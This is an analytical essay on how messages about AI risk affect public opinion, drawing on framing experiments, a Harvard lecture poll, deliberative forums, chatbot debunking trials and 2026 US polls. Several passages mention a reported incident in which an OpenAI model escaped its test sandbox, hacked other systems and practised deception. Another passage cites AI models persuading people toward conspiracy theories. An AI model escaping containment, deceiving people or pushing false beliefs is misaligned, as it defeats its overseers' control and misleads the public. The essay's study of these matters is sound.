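The result goes against the authors' own inclinations, which makes it easier to believe. They want policies that reduce the risk of extinction, and they write that warnings of mortal danger are what moved them to act. They may still have reason to favour a finding that supports a new kind of campaign, and other features of the test limit what it shows:

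- The method ranks messages against each other. A message that comes last could still persuade many people, and no group went without messages to show whether it did. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did change their views after reading about catastrophe.
- Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say on a theme. A single unpopular slogan about a chatbot therapist pulled down the whole mental health average.
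- People chose what they thought would make them act, and nobody checked whether they acted. In the team's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom linked their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low score of extinction. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly on AI messages. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an obvious counterexample because it moved public opinion about nuclear war, but they argue that its viewers already knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If so, extinction may score badly because people have no real example to connect it to.

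Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July 2026 script cited warnings from Elon Musk and from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and practised deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

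This evidence is suggestive but weaker than an experiment, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds and a few focus groups can't represent a country. But the August script was as much about catastrophe as the July one, which suggests that "concrete" and "near-term" are separate qualities. A campaign may be able to talk about catastrophe successfully if it has a real event to describe.

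The participants in July supported six specific policies, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates of those policies may therefore not need to frighten people about extinction.

It is also unclear whether extinction warnings have failed with the public. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the very low number of internet searches for "AI extinction" and the lack of strong evidence that concern is growing. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory reports that awareness rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12%, 15% and then 24% in later surveys, though it calls its method rough. Both could be right, because a person can know that some experts fear extinction without searching for it or signing anything.

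### How much of a first reaction would remain

In tests of AI risk messages from 2025 and 2026, researchers do not appear to have questioned readers again days or weeks later, and they did not in earlier tests either. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video, and their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. They gave the second estimate right after the first and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. The Observatory did not study how long the effect lasted, but it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

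Less than half of an attitude change may last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people whose attitudes an AI had changed in conversation kept only about 14% of the change a median of ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on donations to charity, people's extra willingness to give had disappeared after about four and a half months.

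If the effect of a headline faded just as much, Hoes and Gilardi's 0.28-point increase would shrink to 0.04 points. Their June experiment, with 4,800 people, could measure such differences only to within about 0.1 points either way, so researchers would need more than ten times as many people to reliably detect an effect that small. A follow-up of ordinary size that found no effect would not prove that the effect had disappeared.

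The tiny effect that remains after people read one set of headlines might still matter if they see hundreds of them, or if an early one changes how they read the rest, as happened with nanotechnology. None of the AI tests can show whether either happens, because each ended within a single session, while real news reaches people over months. The tests also gave participants no fuller information, so they can't show whether alarm about a real incident would last after a careful explanation of what the model did.

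### Choosing a tone

The evidence favours different tones for different aims. Frightening messages are better at convincing people that the danger is serious and at winning support for a pause. Hopeful messages seem to win as much support for regulation, and readers find them more credible, provided they describe something that could reduce the danger. Compared with no message, either tone makes people slightly more likely to say they intend to read more or talk about the subject. Most of this evidence comes from Roniger's study, so a communicator with the money should test several articles of each tone before relying on these findings.

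Roniger also advises communicators to decide whether to raise people's estimate of the risk as far as possible or only to a certain level. If readers already overestimate a danger, the more a frightening article raises their estimate, the less accurate that estimate becomes.

### When alarms come to nothing

People who have heard many warnings that came to nothing may ignore the next one. None of the studies above tested this with AI, but we can work out how much doubt would be reasonable.

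Suppose an expert warns that there is a 10% chance of a serious AI disaster each year. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is right, and that the yearly risk is 1% if the expert is wrong. If a year passes without a disaster, the reader's confidence in the expert should fall only to about 48%, because such a year has a 90% probability if the expert is right and 99% if not. After ten such years, the reader's confidence should be about 28%. If the expert had instead warned of a 90% chance, one year without a disaster should cut it to about 9%.

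A warning that gives a modest probability can stay credible through many years without a disaster, while one that sounds certain loses credibility after the first. When a headline leaves out the probability, an expert who said "10%" may lose credibility as if she had said "disaster is coming", because that is all most readers saw.

Nobody will be able to look back and see that a warning of extinction was correct, so every such warning that people can check will look false or premature. Communicators can partly solve this by naming smaller events that should happen first if the warning is right, such as models escaping from test environments, and by saying what would make them less worried. They should also distinguish forecasts that did not come true from false reports. A forecast of a possible disaster may have been reasonable even if the disaster did not happen, but a report of an event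 that never took place was wrong and needs a correction that explains what really happened.

### Warning honestly about an uncertain danger

During the pandemic, scientists had to correct dangerous falsehoods using research they were not sure would hold up. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), Scheufele says this left them exposed when the findings changed. He advises communicators to explain how scientists produce, test and revise findings, and not to promise that any one finding is certain. For AI, that means telling readers what researchers observed, what they infer from it, and what they might later revise.

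The sandbox incident, for example, is evidence that a model can break out of a test environment and deceive people, and readers who did not know this was possible should become more worried. But it is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, and a script that moves quickly from one to the other uses readers' horror at the incident in place of an argument. An honest script would include the steps in between, such as whether developers could have stopped the model and whether more capable models will be harder to stop.

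Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine learning researchers whose median estimate of the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction was 5%. A campaigner could truthfully write that half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or more, and a sceptic could write that half put it at 5% or less. Reporting the median and how widely the answers varied would serve readers better than either statement.

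Hopeful messages can also mislead. If an article wins support for regulation by describing a safeguard that nobody has built, its readers will be wrong about how safe they are, even if the law they support is good.

Campaigners who follow the advice to talk about jobs and children face a question about their motives. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules won through these concerns, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They say this openly in their paper and admit that the plan could get no further than parental controls and warning labels. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots may not know about this larger aim. The petition is honest if its claims about chatbots are true and the rules would be worth having just to protect children. But the organizers would be wise to mention their larger worry too, because a parent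 who discovers it later may stop believing what they said about chatbots.

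## What changed after an hour of argument about AI risk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public lecture at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, its co-author, spoke for 13 minutes about why he thinks sufficiently advanced AI would wipe out humanity. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has long warned of this danger. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

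Unlike a headline, an hour of argument leaves time for objections. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. For example, he asked whether today's language models might be easier to align with human wishes than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing.

The audience answered the same questions in an anonymous poll before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The main question was how great the existential risk from AI is if AI companies continue largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

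Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which is the smallest increase it could show. Most people (54) kept the same answer, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. Average confidence in the estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

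After the event, Kestin and Soares also asked people how much they had known about the subject before that day.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Same answer | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

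The nine newcomers who went up moved by about 20 points on average, or roughly one range. The experts' average fell because two of the ten moved down by about one range each. If two people change their minds at random, both will go down one time in four, so the experts' result is weak evidence of any effect.

### How much of the rise to believe

This audience was already alarmed. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% on a nearly identical question that left out the assumption about unimpeded companies. Before the lecture, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who find the book's title absurd probably did not attend, so the results describe an audience that was already partly persuaded.

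The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Soares also had an interest in the result, as an author of both the book and the paper. The paper discloses most of these weaknesses.

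Even taken at face value, the rise is modest for an hour of argument. The Existential Risk Observatory's single article or video raised estimates by about as many points, from a much lower starting point. The odds implied by the estimates rose by a factor of about 1.6 among the Observatory's participants and about 1.3 among the Harvard audience. The comparison is rough because the groups and questions differed, but it gives no sign that an hour of live argument changes people's estimates much more than a few minutes of reading or watching.

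Kestin and Soares collected no identifying information, so they could not easily go back to the same people to see how long the rise lasted.

### Correcting a first impression or making one

The newcomers changed their minds most, as we would expect from Bayes' rule if the arguments were good. Soares's case gives people a reason to change their minds when they first hear it, but those who have read a great deal about AI risk have already taken it into account.

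But newcomers would also move most if the arguments were bad, because they would be the least able to spot the flaws. Before the event, how much people knew made no clear difference to their estimates. Afterwards, people who had known less gave higher estimates. If the hour had mainly taught newcomers what the experts already knew, we might expect the two groups' estimates to have moved closer together, but they moved apart. This is only a hint, because there were just ten experts and they were self-described.

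People answered the familiarity question after the lecture, so their answers may also reflect how it affected them. Someone who had just changed their mind might conclude that they had known very little before, while someone who was unmoved might feel that they already knew the arguments. This could explain some of the pattern in the table.

Confidence rose most among the newcomers, by 0.80 points on the five-point scale. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. But simply hearing a persuasive case would produce the same pattern. The newcomers had heard one committed advocate and a moderator who presented other people's objections. If they had also learned how widely specialists disagree, they could reasonably have ended up with higher estimates and less confidence in them.

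The lecture seems to have formed first impressions more than it corrected them. Most newcomers arrived with a guess in the middle of the scale, and the hour left some of them with a higher estimate and more confidence in it. That estimate may be right, but a newcomer who left Harvard feeling sure might read the next neutral AI story as support for her view, as people with clear first opinions did in Druckman and Bolsen's nanotechnology experiment.

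### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls give people a more balanced education. Researchers survey a sample of the public and give them briefing material with arguments on both sides. Participants discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls on AI.

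The forum with the fullest published figures took place over a weekend in October 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook and makes its own chatbots, commissioned it to find out how people think chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108 people who only filled in the surveys.

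| | Said AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

People became more worried after learning about AI at Harvard, but more favourable after learning about it at Meta's weekend event. Both results make sense given the subjects, since the weekend covered matters such as privacy, offensive jokes and romantic chatbots, and none of the proposals concerned extinction. Learning about AI can shift opinion either way, so a finding that informed people are calmer or more frightened means little until we know what they learned and who chose it. An advisory committee vetted Meta's briefing material, which is some protection, but Meta chose the question.

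The weekend's discussion may not fully explain why participants became more positive about AI. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group only on the policy proposals, so opinion might have improved that autumn without any deliberation. Many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, and may have become more positive because they liked it.

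The comparison on the policy proposals is more solid and shows fairly small effects. Across 36 proposals in four countries, participants differed significantly from the control group in 30 of 144 comparisons, when chance would produce about seven. In the United States, they differed on only four of the 36 proposals, when chance would produce about two. The largest American change was a fall in support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Chang and colleagues reasonably point out that it is also useful to know which opinions survive a weekend of counterarguments.

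People also became more critical in some ways. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, while in every country fewer people thought chatbots would make students lose the ability to think critically. The simplest version of the affect heuristic, in which a better mood leads to more favorable judgments, doesn't explain why someone would come to like AI more and also acknowledge one of its faults more readily.

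At the weekend event, the views of participants who had used chatbots and those who had not generally moved closer together. At the Harvard lecture, the views of listeners who were familiar with the topic and those who were not moved apart. This may be because the weekend had competing experts and the lecture had one speaker, but the two events differed in so many ways that this is a guess.

Later polls by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab covered other everyday subjects. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law about software that makes decisions on matters such as jobs, health care and housing. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* covers a poll that November in which 503 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents. They were cautious about agents handling medical or financial matters but open to it with safeguards, such as requiring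 the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

Citizens' juries, in which a few dozen people hear witnesses and agree on recommendations, are less useful here because they usually publish the group's recommendations and seldom measure each member's opinion before and after.

Whether people do the arguing themselves also seems to matter. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. In one version, people joined a discussion with AI agents, and in another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. People's views changed in both, but more when they took part directly.

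People in a group discussion can change their views for reasons other than the quality of the arguments. In thousands of simulated discussions between AI agents, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the final budget if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative or spoke later. Whether they argued with logic or with personal stories made no clear difference. Human groups may be less swayed by such things, but the Harvard audience heard one man speak at length, and his side took up most of the hour.

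Chang and colleagues report no follow-up months later, though such follow-ups are possible. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin used a one-year follow-up of an earlier American deliberation to study whether participants become more thoughtful voters.

### Eight minutes with a chatbot

The best evidence that a conversation can lastingly change a settled belief comes from research on conspiracy theories. Psychologists had tended to think that people hold such theories to meet a need for control or belonging, and that facts would therefore not change their minds.

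Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation that took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

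Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, more than a quarter of the treatment group ended up below the scale's midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

The researchers followed up with the people in the first study after ten days and after two months. At two months, the average belief was within 0.05 points of its level right after the conversation. About 14% of people did not reply, but even if all of them had returned to their old belief, the drop would still be 12.7 points, about three quarters of the original effect.

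Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the researchers behind these figures applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released a corrected dataset with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Their summary still gives a fall of about 20% that was present two months later, so the exact numbers above may shift a little but the finding stands. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

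The evidence itself seems to be what changes people's minds. In *Just the facts*, the same three researchers tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. It failed only when they told the AI to persuade people without offering counterevidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an expert and others they were talking to an AI, and it made no difference. A review of many such experiments, summarized in PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, also supports this, finding that disputing particular dates and numbers worked better than encouraging scepticism in general.

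These changes lasted much better than those in the AI persuasion study described earlier, which had mostly faded after about ten months. Part of the difference is that these changes were measured after only two months. They may also have lasted because a conspiracy theory often rests on a few pieces of supposed evidence, and people who stop believing that evidence have little reason to return to the theory. People who change their minds on a political issue soon hear the other side again.

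### From conspiracy theories to AI

Some beliefs that people take from AI news are a lot like conspiracy theories in that they are claims about past events, which an informed person can answer with specific facts. One example is the claim that an Air Force drone attacked its operator in a test. A patient conversation would probably correct that belief, and the correction might last.

A belief that AI will probably destroy humanity is a forecast that no existing evidence settles, so we should expect argument to change it less than it changes belief in older conspiracy theories. One trial gives an idea of how much less. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran similar conversations within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September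 2025. Little was yet known, especially about the first gunman, so the AI spent more of its time urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. Belief in a conspiracy fell by about 7 points after each event, roughly half as much as for the older theories, but still 5.6 to 6.5 points more than among people who had only read a list of the known facts.

That trial comes closest to capturing a first reaction to shocking news, but it did not directly measure how long the change lasted. In the follow-ups, the researchers asked about later events instead. When a second gunman appeared two months after the attempt on Trump, people who had taken part in the conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about him. But when the researchers asked people from the Kirk study about a later attack on a church in Michigan, the conversation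 made no detectable difference.

Most of these experimenters measured belief in a statement, but alarm about AI is partly a feeling. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports the closest result on feelings. In their study of 1,224 American adults, talking with an AI reduced belief in the theories and also gave people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews a more favourable one. So correcting a belief can improve a feeling that depends on it. It is unknown whether fear of AI depends on particular beliefs in the same way, and it may not for someone whose fear comes from films or from losing work to a chatbot.

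In the 2024 trial, the effect on belief was smaller among people who distrusted AI, and only 5.8 points among those who called their theory extremely important to how they see the world. Someone who has worried about AI for years may well have both traits. She could also fairly object that a chatbot reassuring her about AI comes from a company that sells it, an objection that a believer in a faked moon landing doesn't have.

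A change of mind can last without being an improvement. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the theory found the AI more informative and came away trusting AI more than those who heard the case against it. The Harvard newcomers' extra confidence is therefore poor evidence that they had learned something true.

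When the researchers later gave the misled participants a correction, it reversed the rise in belief. A similar test for a Harvard audience would be a second evening a few weeks later, with a well-prepared sceptic speaking and the moderator raising Soares's best points. If newcomers' estimates fell straight back, they would have been following the latest speaker. If the estimates settled somewhere in between and stayed there, the two evenings would have given people something closer to a considered view.

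## Polls before and after the AI warnings of September 2026

In the studies described so far, participants agreed to read, listen or argue, and researchers chose what they saw. In September 2026, several warnings about AI reached most Americans through ordinary news within two weeks. Some of the questions pollsters asked afterward were ones they had already been asking for months or years.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic (maker of the Claude AI models), resigned and warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, then put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Calls to slow AI development followed, some from the big AI companies. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69% of Americans said they had followed news about those calls. People were also hearing that OpenAI's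 agents had escaped from a closed test that summer.

Polls published soon after the warnings found widespread concern about AI. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

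Many Americans were already worried about AI before the warnings, so these numbers don't show that the warnings changed anyone's mind. YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025 (Android Central, 2025). A reported 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never become more intelligent than people, so at least 14% called both likely. Both can be true, since a system could be very dangerous without being more intelligent than us, but some people were probably giving a general impression of AI, as in the German survey.

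### Two questions with a before and an after

To see whether opinion changed, we need answers to the same question from the same pollster before and after 8 September. Two pollsters have published such figures. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm than good, or more good than harm, in people's day-to-day lives. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a review for the website Our World in Data, includes Quinnipiac's March figures.

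| Question | Pollster and dates | Sample and margin of error | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2026 | National sample of adults | 36% negative |
| | Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults, ±3 points | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Harm or good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults, at least ±2.6 points | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
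| | Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | National sample of adults | 53% more harm, 34% more good |

("At least" marks a margin worked out from the sample size alone. The real one is somewhat wider, because pollsters weight the answers to match the population.)

Reuters reported the 39% as the highest since it began asking in March. But the rise from 36% has a margin of error of about 4 points, larger than that of either poll, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. With only a few readings since March, a new high isn't unusual even when opinion hasn't changed. The pollsters would have needed about 4,000 people in each poll to have a four in five chance of detecting a real 3-point rise.

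Quinnipiac's figure moved 2 points the other way, which the pollster called little changed from March. Together, the two comparisons make it unlikely that the warnings turned the public sharply against AI in general, but a small shift is possible.

The polls may also have missed a larger shift in opinion about the specific danger the warnings described. Someone who already thought AI was bad for society because of jobs or fake videos would have answered "negative" in August. If Coxon's resignation then convinced her that AI might also kill everyone, she would have given the same answer in September.

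The other September polls have no suitable earlier poll for comparison. AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. In January, 59% gave a similar answer in a Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two pollsters use different methods, so the 5-point difference may not reflect a real change in opinion. CBS News (2026) also polled Americans about AI in May, but asked about jobs.

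The Pew Research Center published a report on AI on 16 September, eight days after Coxon resigned, but it had interviewed the 3,488 respondents in June. A reader could easily have mistaken the report's title, which described Democrats as "now more worried than Republicans", for a response to the warnings.

Support for action on AI was high in September, but it was already high in April. In September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. In April, 75% of respondents to YouGov (2026) already wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more.

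### Worry about extinction since 2023

Since April 2023, YouGov has asked Americans a question that matches the warnings much more closely. It asks how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports the first result, and YouGov asked again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two for 2025.

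| Dates | Sample and margin of error | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults, at least ±0.7 points | 19% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults, at least ±2.2 points | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults, at least ±2.9 points | | 36% |
| March 2025 | Adult citizens | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens, about ±4 points | 16% | 43% |
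| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens, ±3.8 points | 18% | 45% |

In spring 2026 Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been three years earlier. In between, the share who were worried fell by 10 points and then recovered, and both changes are too big to be due to chance.

The fall looks a lot like a first alarm wearing off. The April 2023 survey came shortly after an open letter had asked AI companies to pause some of their work for six months, and the danger was new to many people. Twenty months later, worry had fallen by a fifth, as we might expect from the framing experiments, in which most effects faded unless people kept seeing the same message. This explanation is uncertain, however, because chatbots also became ordinary in those months, and people who had used one without incident may have reconsidered the danger, whether or not their experience was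 good evidence.

The figure recovered before September 2026. It rose by 6 points between March and June 2025, only just more than chance would explain. If worry about extinction can change that much in three months, a similar rise in a September 2026 poll would not by itself suggest that Coxon and Hubinger were the cause.

Opinion about AI in general has moved more steadily toward concern. The share of people telling YouGov that AI's effects on society will be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 and was 46% in April 2026. In Pew's surveys, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026, though Pew slightly changed its introduction to the question in between. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports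 that concern among the young has kept rising. In surveys for Research!America (2026), a group that promotes medical research, people chose between a statement about AI's potential and one about its significant risks. The share who chose the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026.

Jobs are part of the reason. According to Gallup (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30 the increase was 13 points. A graduate who can't find a first job may well come to dislike AI without ever being alarmed by a headline.

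People who use AI tend to have a better opinion of it. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected its effects on society to be positive, and 27% expected negative effects. But MarketingProfs reports that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36% of people overall. As with nanotechnology, neither result shows how using AI or knowing about it affects attitudes, because people may have formed their first attitude before they used AI or learned much about it.

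### How the wording moves the figures

In September, 39% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI has a negative impact on society, and about half were unsure or gave no answer. Three weeks later, from 9 to 13 October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, so almost everybody took a side. The 18-point gap between the polls probably has much more to do with the answer choices they offered than with anything that happened in early October.

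Roser's comparison of five surveys shows how much a middle option can affect poll results. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, whereas 42% called AI good in the ABC poll. The negative answers differed much less, at 52% in the Pew survey and 57% in the ABC poll. A middle option therefore seems to attract mostly people with a mildly favourable view, and anyone who wants the public to look hostile or evenly divided can choose the question accordingly. In all five surveys, however, more people were negative than positive.

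Questions about extinction vary even more, because they ask about different things:

- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it *likely* that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The interviews took place between 29 May and 3 June 2026.
- In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 45% were *concerned* that AI will end the human race.
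- In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival.

A person could consistently give the alarmed answer to Quinnipiac and the calm one to Jain. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% doesn't think it likely but has good reason to be concerned, and "could potentially threaten" is a weak claim to agree with. The three figures therefore don't show a rise from 27% in June to 73% in September.

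Some changes to a poll question's wording or placement hardly affect the answers. In 2023 critics suggested that YouGov had alarmed people before asking about extinction, because the survey had just mentioned a pause in AI development and fears of profound risks. YouGov moved the question, added an option for people who thought extinction was impossible, and asked again. The results were almost the same, with 46% concerned and 10% choosing the new option. Early in 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned.

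Roser compared only surveys that had selected people at random, which excluded YouGov's and all others that draw on panels anyone can sign up to. In one sign-up poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew put the same question to a random sample and got 3%. The longest record of worry about extinction comes from a sign-up panel, a kind that can be badly wrong about rare opinions. Its trend is more reliable than its level, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out when we compare years, though we can't be sure that the bias does stay the same.

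People can also tell a pollster they are worried about AI without thinking about it much otherwise. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Many of that quarter may have had no active fear for a headline to sustain, only an opinion they would give if asked.

### Liberals and conservatives moved apart

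In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry that AI would end humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were worried, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 19-point rise among liberals is much too large to be sampling error. The conservative figure barely changed between the two polls, but we can't tell from them whether it dipped in 2024, as the national figure did.

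Democrats and Republicans already differed on AI before the September warnings. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and the parties were 9 points apart on YouGov's early 2026 question about "a technology" ending humanity. The gaps were wider in the September polls, but those polls asked different questions. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. AP-NORC also found that the two parties agreed on whether the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

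Emotion alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. If people heard that AI could kill everyone, felt afraid, and judged the danger by their fear, worry should have risen among both conservatives and liberals, even if they had started at different levels. Conservatives fear death as much as liberals do, and the warnings were national news. In 2023 the two groups' levels of worry were also nearly the same.

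The explanation could still hold if the two groups felt differently about the same news. YouGov's April 2026 survey, which let people choose any number of words for their feelings about AI, gives a little evidence on this. In the survey, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose "concerned", compared with 46% of Donald Trump's voters, but nearly equal shares chose "scared" (25% and 23%). The gap in "scared" was a bit wider by party (31% of Democrats, 24% of Republicans), but could still be due to chance. Democrats seem to have been more concerned about AI than Republicans but not much more scared of it. This fits poorly with an explanation based on fear, although choosing words from a list is a crude measure of emotion.

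People's views of the messenger may matter more. In focus groups that Engagious ran in July 2026, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals more than conservatives, and September's warnings came from the same industry. The identity effect that Kahan found with nanotechnology would also produce a split like this one. It would explain the timing too, because in 2023 few people knew what someone like them was supposed to think about AI, but by 2026 they had heard politicians and commentators discuss it for three years.

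Other possible explanations are less psychological. Liberals and conservatives read and watch different news, so one group may have seen the warnings more often than the other. Worry about AI also depends on who will be handling it, and only 31% of adults in AP-NORC's poll approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. A liberal with no confidence in the government could reasonably see more danger in AI than a conservative who trusts the government. Some of the change might also come from people changing how they identify politically, if those worried about AI companies were more likely to start calling themselves liberal.

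American politics can't explain all of the increase in worry. YouGov found worry growing in Britain too in the week of the September warnings (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*).

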